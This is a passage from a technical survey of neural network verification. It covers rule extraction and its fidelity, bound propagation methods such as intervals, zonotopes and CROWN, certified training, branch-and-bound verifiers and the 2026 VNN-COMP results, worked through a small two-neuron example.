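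In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured fidelity directly on much larger networks. They used language models with 0.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify texts, for example as spam or not spam. J-Miner translates the model's internal activations into words, such as "worse" or "amazing", which need not appear in the text. Each word's presence or absence in this translation becomes a yes-or-no variable, and a simple scoring rule combines the variables into a decision. On average across six two-class tasks, a rule with one variable matched the classifier's decisions 76.7% of the time, and a rule with 16 variables matched them 88.8% of the time.

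Agreement was much lower on the texts that matter most for verification, those the classifiers got wrong. On 281 such test texts, the rules gave the same wrong answer in only 66.2% of cases. With two classes, the rules must have given the right answer for the remaining third, so a reviewer working from the rules would have missed those errors. Spam filters differ greatly from flight controllers, and the figure may be different there. Still, the result is a measured instance of Zhou's dilemma that can't be seen in the average fidelity of 88.8%.

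### Proving that a rule holds

A reviewer could avoid the problem of fidelity by proving each extracted rule about the network itself. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proves that checking whether a set of rules holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. Each rule has the same form as the properties that engineers write by hand, with a condition on the input and a conclusion about the output.

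A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For rules, the natural certificate is a counterexample. Wurm instead uses a list of which neurons are on and which are off at the counterexample. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly decide whether some input fits the list and breaks the rule. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, so a method that quickly checked every rule on every network would also quickly solve every other problem in the class. Nobody knows of such a method. The result is about the worst case, so individual rules can be easy to check. For example, one line of algebra proved that the two-neuron alarm always sounds when x1 is above 0.5.

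Wurm proves the hardness by a reduction from 3SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses, each with three parts joined by "or", and all the clauses must be true together. For example:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. The reduction builds a ReLU network that imitates the formula:

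1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Two or three ReLU neurons together can compute a function clip(z) that equals 0 below 0, z between 0 and 1, and 1 above 1.
3. For each input x, the network computes clip(2x − 1), which stands for the variable, and clip(1 − 2x), which stands for its negation. At least one of the two is always 0, so an input such as 0.5 cannot count as both true and false.
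4. For each clause, the network adds up the values of its three parts and clips the sum. The result can reach 1 only if at least one part is positive.
5. With q clauses, the output is ReLU(sum of the clause values − (q − 1)), which reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1.

The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" holds exactly when no choice of values makes the formula true. In the example, setting a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0 gives both clauses the value 1, so the output is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 and the rule fails. An algorithm that checks such rules quickly could therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

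*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) presents an extraction method built around verifying rules, although Wurm, writing later, knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules. The method, validity interval analysis, takes the ranges that a rule allows for the inputs and outputs and uses linear programming to work out which values each neuron can have. It proves the rule if no consistent values remain for an input that satisfies the rule's condition but breaks its conclusion. The analysis is approximate, so it can fail to confirm a true rule.

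Even if every rule were proved, the rules could not fully replace the network. According to another of Wurm's theorems, a finite set of rules can determine a ReLU network's output for every input only if that output is constant. If the output varies, there is some small region where it changes steadily and where each rule's condition is either true throughout or false throughout. We can rearrange the outputs slightly within that region without breaking any rule, so the same rules fit at least two different networks. This limit applies to numerical outputs. Three oblique rules exactly describe the on-off decision of the two-neuron alarm: alarm if x1 is above 0.5, x1 + x2 is above 1, or x1 − x2 is above 1.

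### Turning a ReLU network into an exact tree

The limit disappears if a rule's conclusion can be a formula in the inputs. Once we know which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the inputs. A decision tree can therefore test the neurons one after another and end in leaves that each contain a formula. For the two-neuron network, the complete tree is:

| Is x1 + x2 above 0? | Is x1 − x2 above 0? | Output | Alarm |
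|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | y = 2·x1 | if x1 is above 0.5 |
| yes | no | y = x1 + x2 | if x1 + x2 is above 1 |
| no | yes | y = x1 − x2 | if x1 − x2 is above 1 |
| no | no | y = 0 | never |

The tree gives the same output as the network for every input, so its fidelity is 100% by construction. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm for building one from a network that controls a machine by choosing the action with the highest score.

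The drawback is that each neuron can double the number of leaves. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), which describes an early version of the conversion, notes that the tree therefore grows exponentially with the network. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) use the same fact in reverse in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, training M neurons to represent a tree with 2^M leaves. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so the full tree could have up to 2³⁰⁰ leaves, or about 10⁹⁰. Most of these would be empty because no input produces that combination of active neurons, but finding out which ones are empty takes a lot of computation.

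Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, keep the tree small by building only the branches that at least one training example uses. Each branch is exact, and their method, RENTT, can add more branches later. The missing branches are a serious gap for verification, because a property that holds on every branch of the tree may still fail for an input unlike any in the training data. If the training data for the two-neuron network contained only points where both neurons are on or both are off, the tree would lack the two middle rows of the table, including the alarm at (0.4, 0.9). Monke and colleagues also acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand, since every test can involve all the inputs. They use the trees mainly to calculate how much each input contributes to an answer, and expect scaling difficulties on image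 tasks.

### Rules that replace the network

The rules discussed so far only describe a network that remains in the product. Developers can instead use the rules in place of the network. According to Zhou, rules meant to explain a network should be judged only by their fidelity, or how closely they agree with it, while rules meant to replace it should be judged only by their accuracy.

The choice also determines whether a proof about the rule applies to the product. The property "the alarm never sounds when x1 is 0.5 or less" is true of the one-line rule but false of the two-neuron network, which sounds the alarm at (0.4, 0.9). Conversely, "the alarm always sounds when x1 + x2 is above 1" is true of the network but false of the rule. If the product runs the network, a proof about the rule guarantees nothing about the product, even at a fidelity of 99%, because the property may fail in the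 remaining 1%. To extend the proof, we would have to prove that the rule and the network agree on every relevant input, which is itself a verification problem about the network. If the product runs the rule, the proof applies directly, although an engineer still has to check the code and the hardware.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) follows this plan for control. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions, such as pushing a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The resulting controller is called a policy. The paper's algorithm, VIPER, uses the neural policy as a teacher for a decision tree, and researchers then verify the tree. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, sets out the training loop:

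1. The current tree controls the simulated system, and VIPER records the states that occur.
2. The neural policy supplies the action it would have chosen in each of these states.
3. VIPER adds these pairs to the examples from earlier rounds.
4. It draws a new training set from all the examples, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly. The weight is the value of the state under the neural policy minus the value of the worst available action.
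5. It trains a new tree on this set and starts again. At the end it keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

The tree has to choose the actions in step 1 because its mistakes lead to states that the neural policy would never reach. A tree trained only on the neural policy's own runs would have no examples of how to recover. The weighting in step 4 addresses the weakness of plain fidelity by giving little weight to disagreements about unimportant actions and much more to those just before the pole falls. The 2018 paper reports that its trees achieved perfect reward in the tasks where they were verified.

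A tree like this is easy to analyse because each path from the root to a leaf corresponds to a box of inputs with one fixed action. A tree with 15 tests therefore has only 16 cases to check. The paths can also serve as the low-level requirements that a network lacks. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) converts a ReLU policy network into an exactly equivalent oblique tree rather than an approximation, but this is practical only for small networks.

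Replacing a network with extracted rules reduces accuracy. TREPAN's trees were 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks they came from, and the rules in *xDNN(ASP)* were 1.2 to 2.5 points less accurate. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the function, and a developer may well prefer a slightly worse controller with a proof to a better one without. The rules can also still depend on a neural network. Gao and colleagues made their rules run without the original classifier, but needed a second neural network, with 33 million parameters, to set the rules' variables from the text. A camera-based component would have the same problem, because a readable rule about pedestrians can be applied only after something has detected legs and faces in the pixels. Such components have to keep the network, and a proof has to deal with its weights directly.

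## Bounding a network's outputs

A proof about the network itself has to cover every input in D_in, and even a small box contains infinitely many. Most verification tools therefore calculate with whole sets of values, a method called bound propagation. They start from a simple shape that contains all the permitted inputs, then compute for each layer in turn a shape that is certain to contain every value its neurons can take. If every point in the last shape is an acceptable output, the property holds.

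The last shape is usually larger than the exact set of outputs, which is too complicated to compute. This over-approximation can keep the method from proving a true property, but it cannot lead to a proof of a false one. Suppose that a network's outputs lie between 0 and 2 and the method encloses them between 0 and 3. The property "y is at most 2.5" is true, but the method has not ruled out outputs between 2.5 and 3, so it returns "unknown". If another network could output 2.6, any enclosure of its outputs would contain 2.6, so the method could not prove this false property. This guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, since rounding could push a computed upper bound slightly below its exact value.

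The underlying theory is abstract interpretation, which is also the basis of Astrée. Urban and Miné trace it to work on ordinary programs in the late 1970s. An analysis needs a family of shapes and a rule for carrying a shape through each operation in the network. One faulty rule would make the whole analysis unsound, and *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents a way to check the rules automatically.

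### Intervals

The simplest shape is a box, with one interval for each neuron. If a neuron computes z = b + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn and each x_i lies between l_i and u_i, then

upper bound of z = b + (sum of w_i·u_i over positive weights) + (sum of w_i·l_i over negative weights)

The formula for the lower bound is the same, with u_i and l_i swapped. ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Computing these bounds takes little more computation than running the network twice.

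Separate intervals for each neuron cannot prove that the two-neuron network's output y is at most 2.5 over its whole input square. Both sums, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and the upper bound on y is 4. The true maximum is 2, because the four formulas in the network's exact tree (2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 0) never exceed 2. The interval bound is too high because it omits the dependence between h1 and h2. Both would have to equal 2 for y to reach 4, but h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 2 requires x2 = −1.

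The same thing can happen when ReLU has no effect. We already know that the alarm stays on if each input moves by up to 0.2 from (0.8, 0.3), because the maximal safe radius there is 0.3. Both neurons are on throughout this region, and y is never below 1.2. Intervals put h1 between 0.7 and 1.5 and h2 between 0.1 and 0.9, which gives a lower bound on y of only 0.8, below the alarm threshold of 1.

### Zonotopes

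A zonotope keeps the link between neurons by writing every value in terms of shared symbols:

x_i = c_i0 + c_i1·e1 + … + c_im·em, with every e between −1 and 1

In the robustness example, x1 = 0.8 + 0.2·e1 and x2 = 0.3 + 0.2·e2. The sums are z1 = 1.1 + 0.2·e1 + 0.2·e2 and z2 = 0.5 + 0.2·e1 − 0.2·e2. Both are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and adding them gives y = 1.6 + 0.4·e1. The e2 terms cancel, so the lower bound is exactly 1.2 and the alarm provably stays on.

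Over the whole square, both sums can be positive or negative. Verification researchers call such neurons unstable. The graph of ReLU then has a bend, which no formula of this kind can reproduce, so the method encloses the graph between two parallel lines. For a neuron with range [l, u] crossing zero, both lines have slope s = u/(u − l), and a new symbol stands for the position between them:

h = s·z + m + m·e_new, where m = −s·l/2

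With l = −2 and u = 2, both s and m are 0.5. Adding the two neurons gives y = x1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is tighter than the 4 that intervals give, but the lower bound is looser, because intervals give the exact minimum of 0. Kwiatkowska and Zhang rank zonotopes as more precise than intervals, which is true of most networks overall but not of every bound.

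Zonotopes remain in use. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists two tools built on them, CORA and PyRAT.

### Linear relaxation

The two lines around ReLU don't have to be parallel. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which chooses the two lines separately. A closely related method, DeepPoly, followed in 2019. For an unstable neuron they use

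α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the bend. Neurons that are always on or always off need no approximation.

*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes how DeepPoly stores four bounds for each neuron: two numbers and two linear formulas in terms of the previous layer. To find an upper bound on the output, the method works backwards:

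1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron with its upper line if its weight is positive, or its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Replace each z with its own weighted sum of the layer before, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs are left, then insert the end of each input's range that gives the largest result.

The lines in step 2 depend on l and u, which the method finds beforehand by treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output.

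For the two-neuron network, the upper lines are h1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 and h2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1. Adding them gives y ≤ 0.5·(z1 + z2) + 2. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, this becomes y ≤ x1 + 2, so y is at most 3. The lower lines with α = 0 give y ≥ 0.

| Method | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 4 |
| Zonotope | −1 | 3 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0 | 0 | 3 |
| True range | 0 | 2 |

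Linear relaxation thus proves the earlier property "the output never exceeds 3", but not "y is at most 2.5".

On larger ReLU networks, the changes that CROWN could prove harmless using separate lines were up to 26% larger than those of an earlier method with parallel lines. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core to analyze a network with over 10,000 neurons.

### Choosing the slopes

The lower line is valid for any α between 0 and 1, but the best α depends on the property being proved. Over the whole square, α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, while α = 1 gives y ≥ 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. If x1 is limited to between 0.6 and 1 and x2 keeps its full range, both neurons are still unstable and α = 0 still gives only y ≥ 0, but α = 1 gives y ≥ 1.2, which proves that the alarm sounds.

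DeepPoly sets each slope to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead adjusts the slopes by gradient steps, a technique also used to train networks. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the steps of this method, called α-CROWN. The method starts with rough ranges from intervals and a slope for each unstable neuron, computes the bound, and works out how a small change in each slope would affect it. It then moves all the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound, brings any that have left the range from 0 to 1 back into it, and repeats. In the restricted example, with the same slope α for both neurons, the lower bound on y is 1.2·α, so each step raises α until it reaches 1.

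Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so a tool can stop after any number of steps without risking a false proof. Each step requires another full pass through the network. Xu and colleagues also adjust the slopes used to compute the ranges of the hidden neurons. Narrower ranges move the upper lines closer to ReLU, so the final bound can be tighter than the best one a linear-programming solver finds with the original ranges.

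None of this lowers the upper bound of 3 for the two-neuron network. Both output weights are positive, so step 2 uses only upper lines, and the ranges from −2 to 2 are already exact.

### Why depth and input size loosen the bounds

Interval errors multiply from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates this with the same two sums, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, but without ReLU. Adding the sums gives 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. If each layer applies the same pair of sums to the previous layer's results, the interval widths double at every layer and the true widths only at every second layer, so after ten layers the intervals are 32 times as wide as the true ranges.

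They measured a similar effect in networks that recognise handwritten digits. They replaced the linear bounds for some hidden neurons with intervals so that they could spread a verification task over two graphics processors. This reduced the lower bounds on the outputs by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

Linear relaxation tracks the inputs through all the layers, so it avoids most of this growth, but each unstable neuron still adds an error. The gap between ReLU and its upper line is widest at z = 0, where it equals −u·l/(u − l). For a range from −r to r, that is r/2. An error in one layer widens the ranges in the next, which makes more neurons unstable and increases their gaps.

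Letting the inputs vary more widely has the same effect from the first layer on, and so does having more inputs. Suppose a neuron's weights are all 0.1 or −0.1 and each input can move by 0.01 in either direction. With 10 inputs, the neuron's sum varies over a range 0.02 wide. With 1,000 inputs, the range is 2 wide and much more likely to include zero. This is one reason proofs about image networks often cover only tiny changes to each pixel.

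### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

We could use both lower lines, requiring h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z together with the upper line. These three conditions form a triangle around the graph of ReLU, and no smaller convex shape (one without dents or holes) contains the graph. The triangle still gives an upper bound of 3 in the running example. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both sums equal 1, and each triangle allows its neuron to output 1.5, although ReLU outputs 1.

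Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much this limit matters in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that such triangles allow for image networks, and found them only slightly better than those from an existing fast method. The smallest image change with which an attack altered a network's answer was still 1.5 to 5 times the size of the largest change that the best bounds could prove harmless. Weak attacks may account for some of that gap, but faster solvers for the same triangles would not close it.

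The limit applies to methods that describe a neuron only by its weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, 2020) still treats each neuron separately but describes its output in terms of all its inputs. For h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), this gives the extra condition h1 ≤ 1 + x2, which holds because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. Similarly, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two conditions gives y ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum and proves that y is at most 2.5. On larger networks, their method verified significantly more properties than similar methods, with a modest increase in computation.

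Another option is to bound several neurons together. In the example, |z1| + |z2| is never more than 2, which gives the joint condition h1 + h2 ≤ 2. Joint conditions take much longer to compute, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes using them only for a small, selected group of neurons.

Joint conditions cannot settle every property either. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves this with a small network. Its first layer turns a square of inputs into a set of pairs (u1, u2) that includes (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). A convex shape that contains the first two points must also contain the third. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every point the first layer can produce. Any method that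 encloses each layer in a convex shape therefore gives a lower bound of 0 or less, although the true minimum is 1.

Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error as large as we like. Mao and colleagues extend the result to methods that handle several layers together, but not to those that handle the entire network at once. A complete verifier, one that settles every property given enough time, therefore needs more than convex bounds. In practice, it also splits the problem into cases.

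### Training a network to have tight bounds

The looseness of the bounds also depends on the weights, which developers can influence during training. In the two-neuron network, interval bounds are loose because x2 raises one sum and lowers the other. If training had set both weights on x2 to zero, the output would be y = 2·ReLU(x1), intervals would give its exact maximum of 2, and the alarm would sound exactly when x1 is above 0.5. This would be an improvement if x2 is irrelevant to the task, but it would make a network that needs x2 less accurate.

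Certified training pushes a network towards such weights. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is for each example. Certified training uses the worst loss that could occur anywhere in a small box around the example. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, but there are estimates on both sides:

loss at the worst point an attack finds ≤ true worst loss ≤ loss computed from interval bounds

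To compute the estimate on the right, the training program uses the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bounds on the other classes' scores. If the loss is low, intervals alone prove the answer robust or come close to doing so.

Intervals work better for this purpose than tighter relaxations, although they are the loosest bounds. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work that attributes this to the way tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise. But training on intervals alone restricts the network too much, so recent methods mix the two estimates:

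loss = (1 − w)·(attack loss) + w·(interval loss)

Lowering w makes the network more accurate on unaltered inputs. It also lets verifiers prove more of its answers robust, until w becomes too small and the number of proofs drops sharply. The mixed loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, but this does not weaken the final proof, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

Melis and colleagues replace the attack loss with a comparison to a "teacher", a network of the same design trained only on attacks. The "student" learns to give the teacher's answers even when an attack has altered its input. They tested both on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and small photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet):

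| Images | Largest change per pixel, as a share of the brightness range | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Student answers correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

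On digits, the student makes about 40% more errors than its teacher at the smaller change and twice as many at the larger one, although the drop in accuracy looks small. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 9 to 20 percentage points lower than its teacher's. The teachers are a lenient standard because they were trained on attacks, which usually lowers accuracy.

In return, developers get networks they can prove something about. For every teacher, the verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. The teachers may well be quite robust. At a change of 2/255, a strong attack left 72.41% of the CIFAR-10 teacher's answers correct, compared with 68.39% of its student's. However, when an attack fails on an image, that doesn't prove that no change of that size would make the network's answer wrong.

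The published figures are probably somewhat too high. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that researchers in this field commonly adjust their training settings on the same test images they use for the final score. When Kaulen and colleagues adjusted the settings on separate images, every method they tried did worse on CIFAR-10.

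They also found that progress has stalled for larger changes. Melis and colleagues' own comparison supports this. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, plain interval training, a 2018 method, classified 35.28% of images correctly with proved robustness, against 35.84% for the new method. The new method classified more unaltered images correctly, 53.69% against 48.51%. A network designed to limit how fast its outputs change with its inputs did better on both measures, with 54.84% correct and 40.39% proved robust, but it did worse than the new method on both at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

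## Turning bounds into proofs by splitting cases

Linear relaxation could not prove or disprove that y is at most 2.5 for the two-neuron network, because the lines around each ReLU gave an upper bound of 3. The error comes from the bend in ReLU, which is a straight line on either side of it. A verifier can therefore treat the two sides as separate cases, "on" and "off", and represent the neuron exactly in each.

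Suppose the verifier splits on h1 first:

- If x1 + x2 is negative, h1 is 0 and y = h2. The upper line for h2, which is 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1, never exceeds 2, so y is at most 2.
- If x1 + x2 is zero or more, h1 equals x1 + x2. Adding the upper line for h2 gives y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which still reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1.

Only the case where h1 is on needs more work, so the verifier splits it on h2. If h2 is also on, y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If h2 is off, y = x1 + x2, which is also at most 2. Every input in the square now belongs to one of three cases, each with an upper bound of 2, which proves that y is at most 2.5.

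The exact decision tree for this network has four leaves, but the proof needed only three cases because the bound was already good enough when h1 was off. Larger networks can be proved only by skipping cases in this way, since an ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off units, too many to check one by one.

The procedure can also show that a property is false. If the property were "y is at most 1.5", the case with both neurons on would contain the input (1, 0), where y = 2. Once a case fixes every neuron as on or off, the network is linear within that case, so a linear-programming solver can find the output's exact maximum and an input that produces it. The method is therefore complete, although it may take a very long time.

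### Why some proofs take very long

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some input in D_in makes a ReLU network break the property is NP-complete. Problems in NP have short certificates for "yes" answers, whereas those in co-NP, the class in Wurm's theorem about extracted rules, have them for "no" answers. Both proofs turn 3SAT formulas into networks, and most computer scientists think no method can solve every problem in either class quickly.

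Even networks built from 3SAT formulas can be manageable in practice. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of 100 such networks, each made from a random formula with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas can be made true. Unlike Wurm's networks, these have a second output, which becomes positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. Four of the verification tools in their 2026 competition settled all 100 formulas.

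### Reluplex and the mixed-integer encoding

Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built for ACAS Xu, puts off splitting for as long as it can. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex searches for a counterexample, and at first treats each neuron's sum z and output h as unrelated variables. A simplified search for an input with y = 2.5 or more could go like this:

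1. Simplex finds values that satisfy all the linear conditions, such as h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.5, with both inputs and both sums at 0.
2. Neither neuron satisfies h = max(0, z). Reluplex repairs h1 by raising z1 to 2, which requires x1 = x2 = 1.
3. Now z2 is 0 but h2 is still 0.5. Raising z2 to 0.5 means lowering x2 to 0.5, which reduces z1 to 1.5 and breaks h1 again.
4. After a set number of repairs to the same neuron, Reluplex splits it into its two cases and continues the search in each.

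Many neurons never reach step 4, because simplex finds a contradiction or a counterexample first. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original ACAS Xu runs still took between seconds and days, and some did not finish. Their 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems. Three tools settled all of them, and the overall winner needed less than three seconds for most. Part of the speedup comes from graphics processors.

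A mixed-integer encoding leaves the splitting to a general-purpose optimisation program. For each neuron whose sum ranges from l to u and can have either sign, the engineer adds a switch d that must be 0 or 1, with four conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

If d = 1, the conditions force h = z, and if d = 0, they force h = 0. The solver then maximises y, or looks for values that break the property.

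The solver first lets d take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the same triangle around ReLU as in the previous section and the same upper bound of 3 for the running example. It then fixes one switch at a time, which produces the same cases as before. Wide ranges from l to u would loosen the first bounds, so for smaller networks α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, computes tight ranges by bound propagation and passes them to a mixed-integer solver.

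### Branch and bound

Most of the strongest tools combine splitting with the fast bounds of linear relaxation, a method known as branch and bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Put the original problem in a queue.
2. Take a problem from the queue and compute its margin, which measures how far the bound is from breaking the property. For "y is at most 2.5", the margin is 2.5 minus the upper bound on y.
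3. If the margin is positive, this problem is finished.
4. If it is negative, choose a neuron, split the problem into its "on" and "off" cases, and put both in the queue. If no neuron is left to split, report that the property is false.
5. If the queue is empty, report that the property holds.

In the example, the margin is −0.5 for the original problem, 0.5 when h1 is off and −0.5 when h1 is on. Splitting the case where h1 is on gives two cases, each with a margin of 0.5, and empties the queue.

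Splitting helps more when the bound calculation uses the conditions that define each case. When h1 is on and h2 is off, y = x1 + x2. This can be as low as −2 over the whole square, but the case includes only inputs where x1 + x2 is at least 0. α,β-CROWN uses this condition by subtracting β·(x1 + x2) from the output, where β is zero or more. The subtraction never raises the output for inputs in the case, so the minimum of (1 − β)·(x1 + x2) over the square is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the bound is 0, the exact minimum for the case. The tool adjusts β together with the slopes α and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

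Ren and colleagues recorded search trees for five image-classification networks. The trees contained 163 to 2,535 subproblems, far fewer than the number of possible on-off patterns. Along 72% to 99% of the paths, depending on the network, the margin never fell from one split to the next. It can fall because the tool chooses new slopes for every case and sometimes finds worse ones. The researchers used this regularity to split several neurons at a time and skip the bound calculations in between, which reduced average running time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems, compared with two existing tools.

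Tools can also split the inputs. If we cut the square into four strips, each 0.5 wide in x2, linear relaxation gives upper bounds of 2.3 for the two inner strips and 2.4 for the two outer ones. This also proves that y is at most 2.5. But splitting inputs cannot prove the true property "y is at most 2", because any box at the corner (1, 1), however small, contains inputs on both sides of the bend in h2, and its bound stays slightly above 2. Splitting neurons proves that property with the same three cases as before.

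Input splitting works well with the five inputs of ACAS Xu but is impractical for images with thousands of pixels. PyRAT splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks. When a combination of cases leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records the reason so that it can rule out other combinations without examining them, a technique borrowed from solvers for logical formulas. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN gained in 2025 a way to discard parts of a case, which more than halved the time needed to verify the stability of neural controllers.

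### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such tools every year since 2020. The 2025 edition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and nine in its extended track. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. Among the seven ranked tools, α,β-CROWN finished ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The July 2026 edition had 13 tools from 11 teams. Its regular track used the 24 benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for, and its extended track had six.

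Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. It scores zero if it runs out of time or stops without an answer. The best tool on each benchmark receives a score of 100 and the others a proportional share, so the maximum total in the 2026 regular track was 2,400. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost.

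| Tool | Score | Accepted proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
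| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%, and all 245 in the extended track. Vibecheck came second in both tracks. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

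SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes, because it does none. It runs an attack to look for a counterexample, then applies bound propagation. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. The comparison is not entirely fair because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but the gap in proofs is so much larger than the gap in counterexamples that it must be mostly due to splitting.

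An engineer cannot expect the 94% success rate on a new network. Almost a third of the instances come from a single benchmark, which consists of two small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. Most teams tuned their tools in advance, though NeuralSAT runs without tuning.

### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

Here are the winner's results on six benchmarks, in order of network size:

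| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

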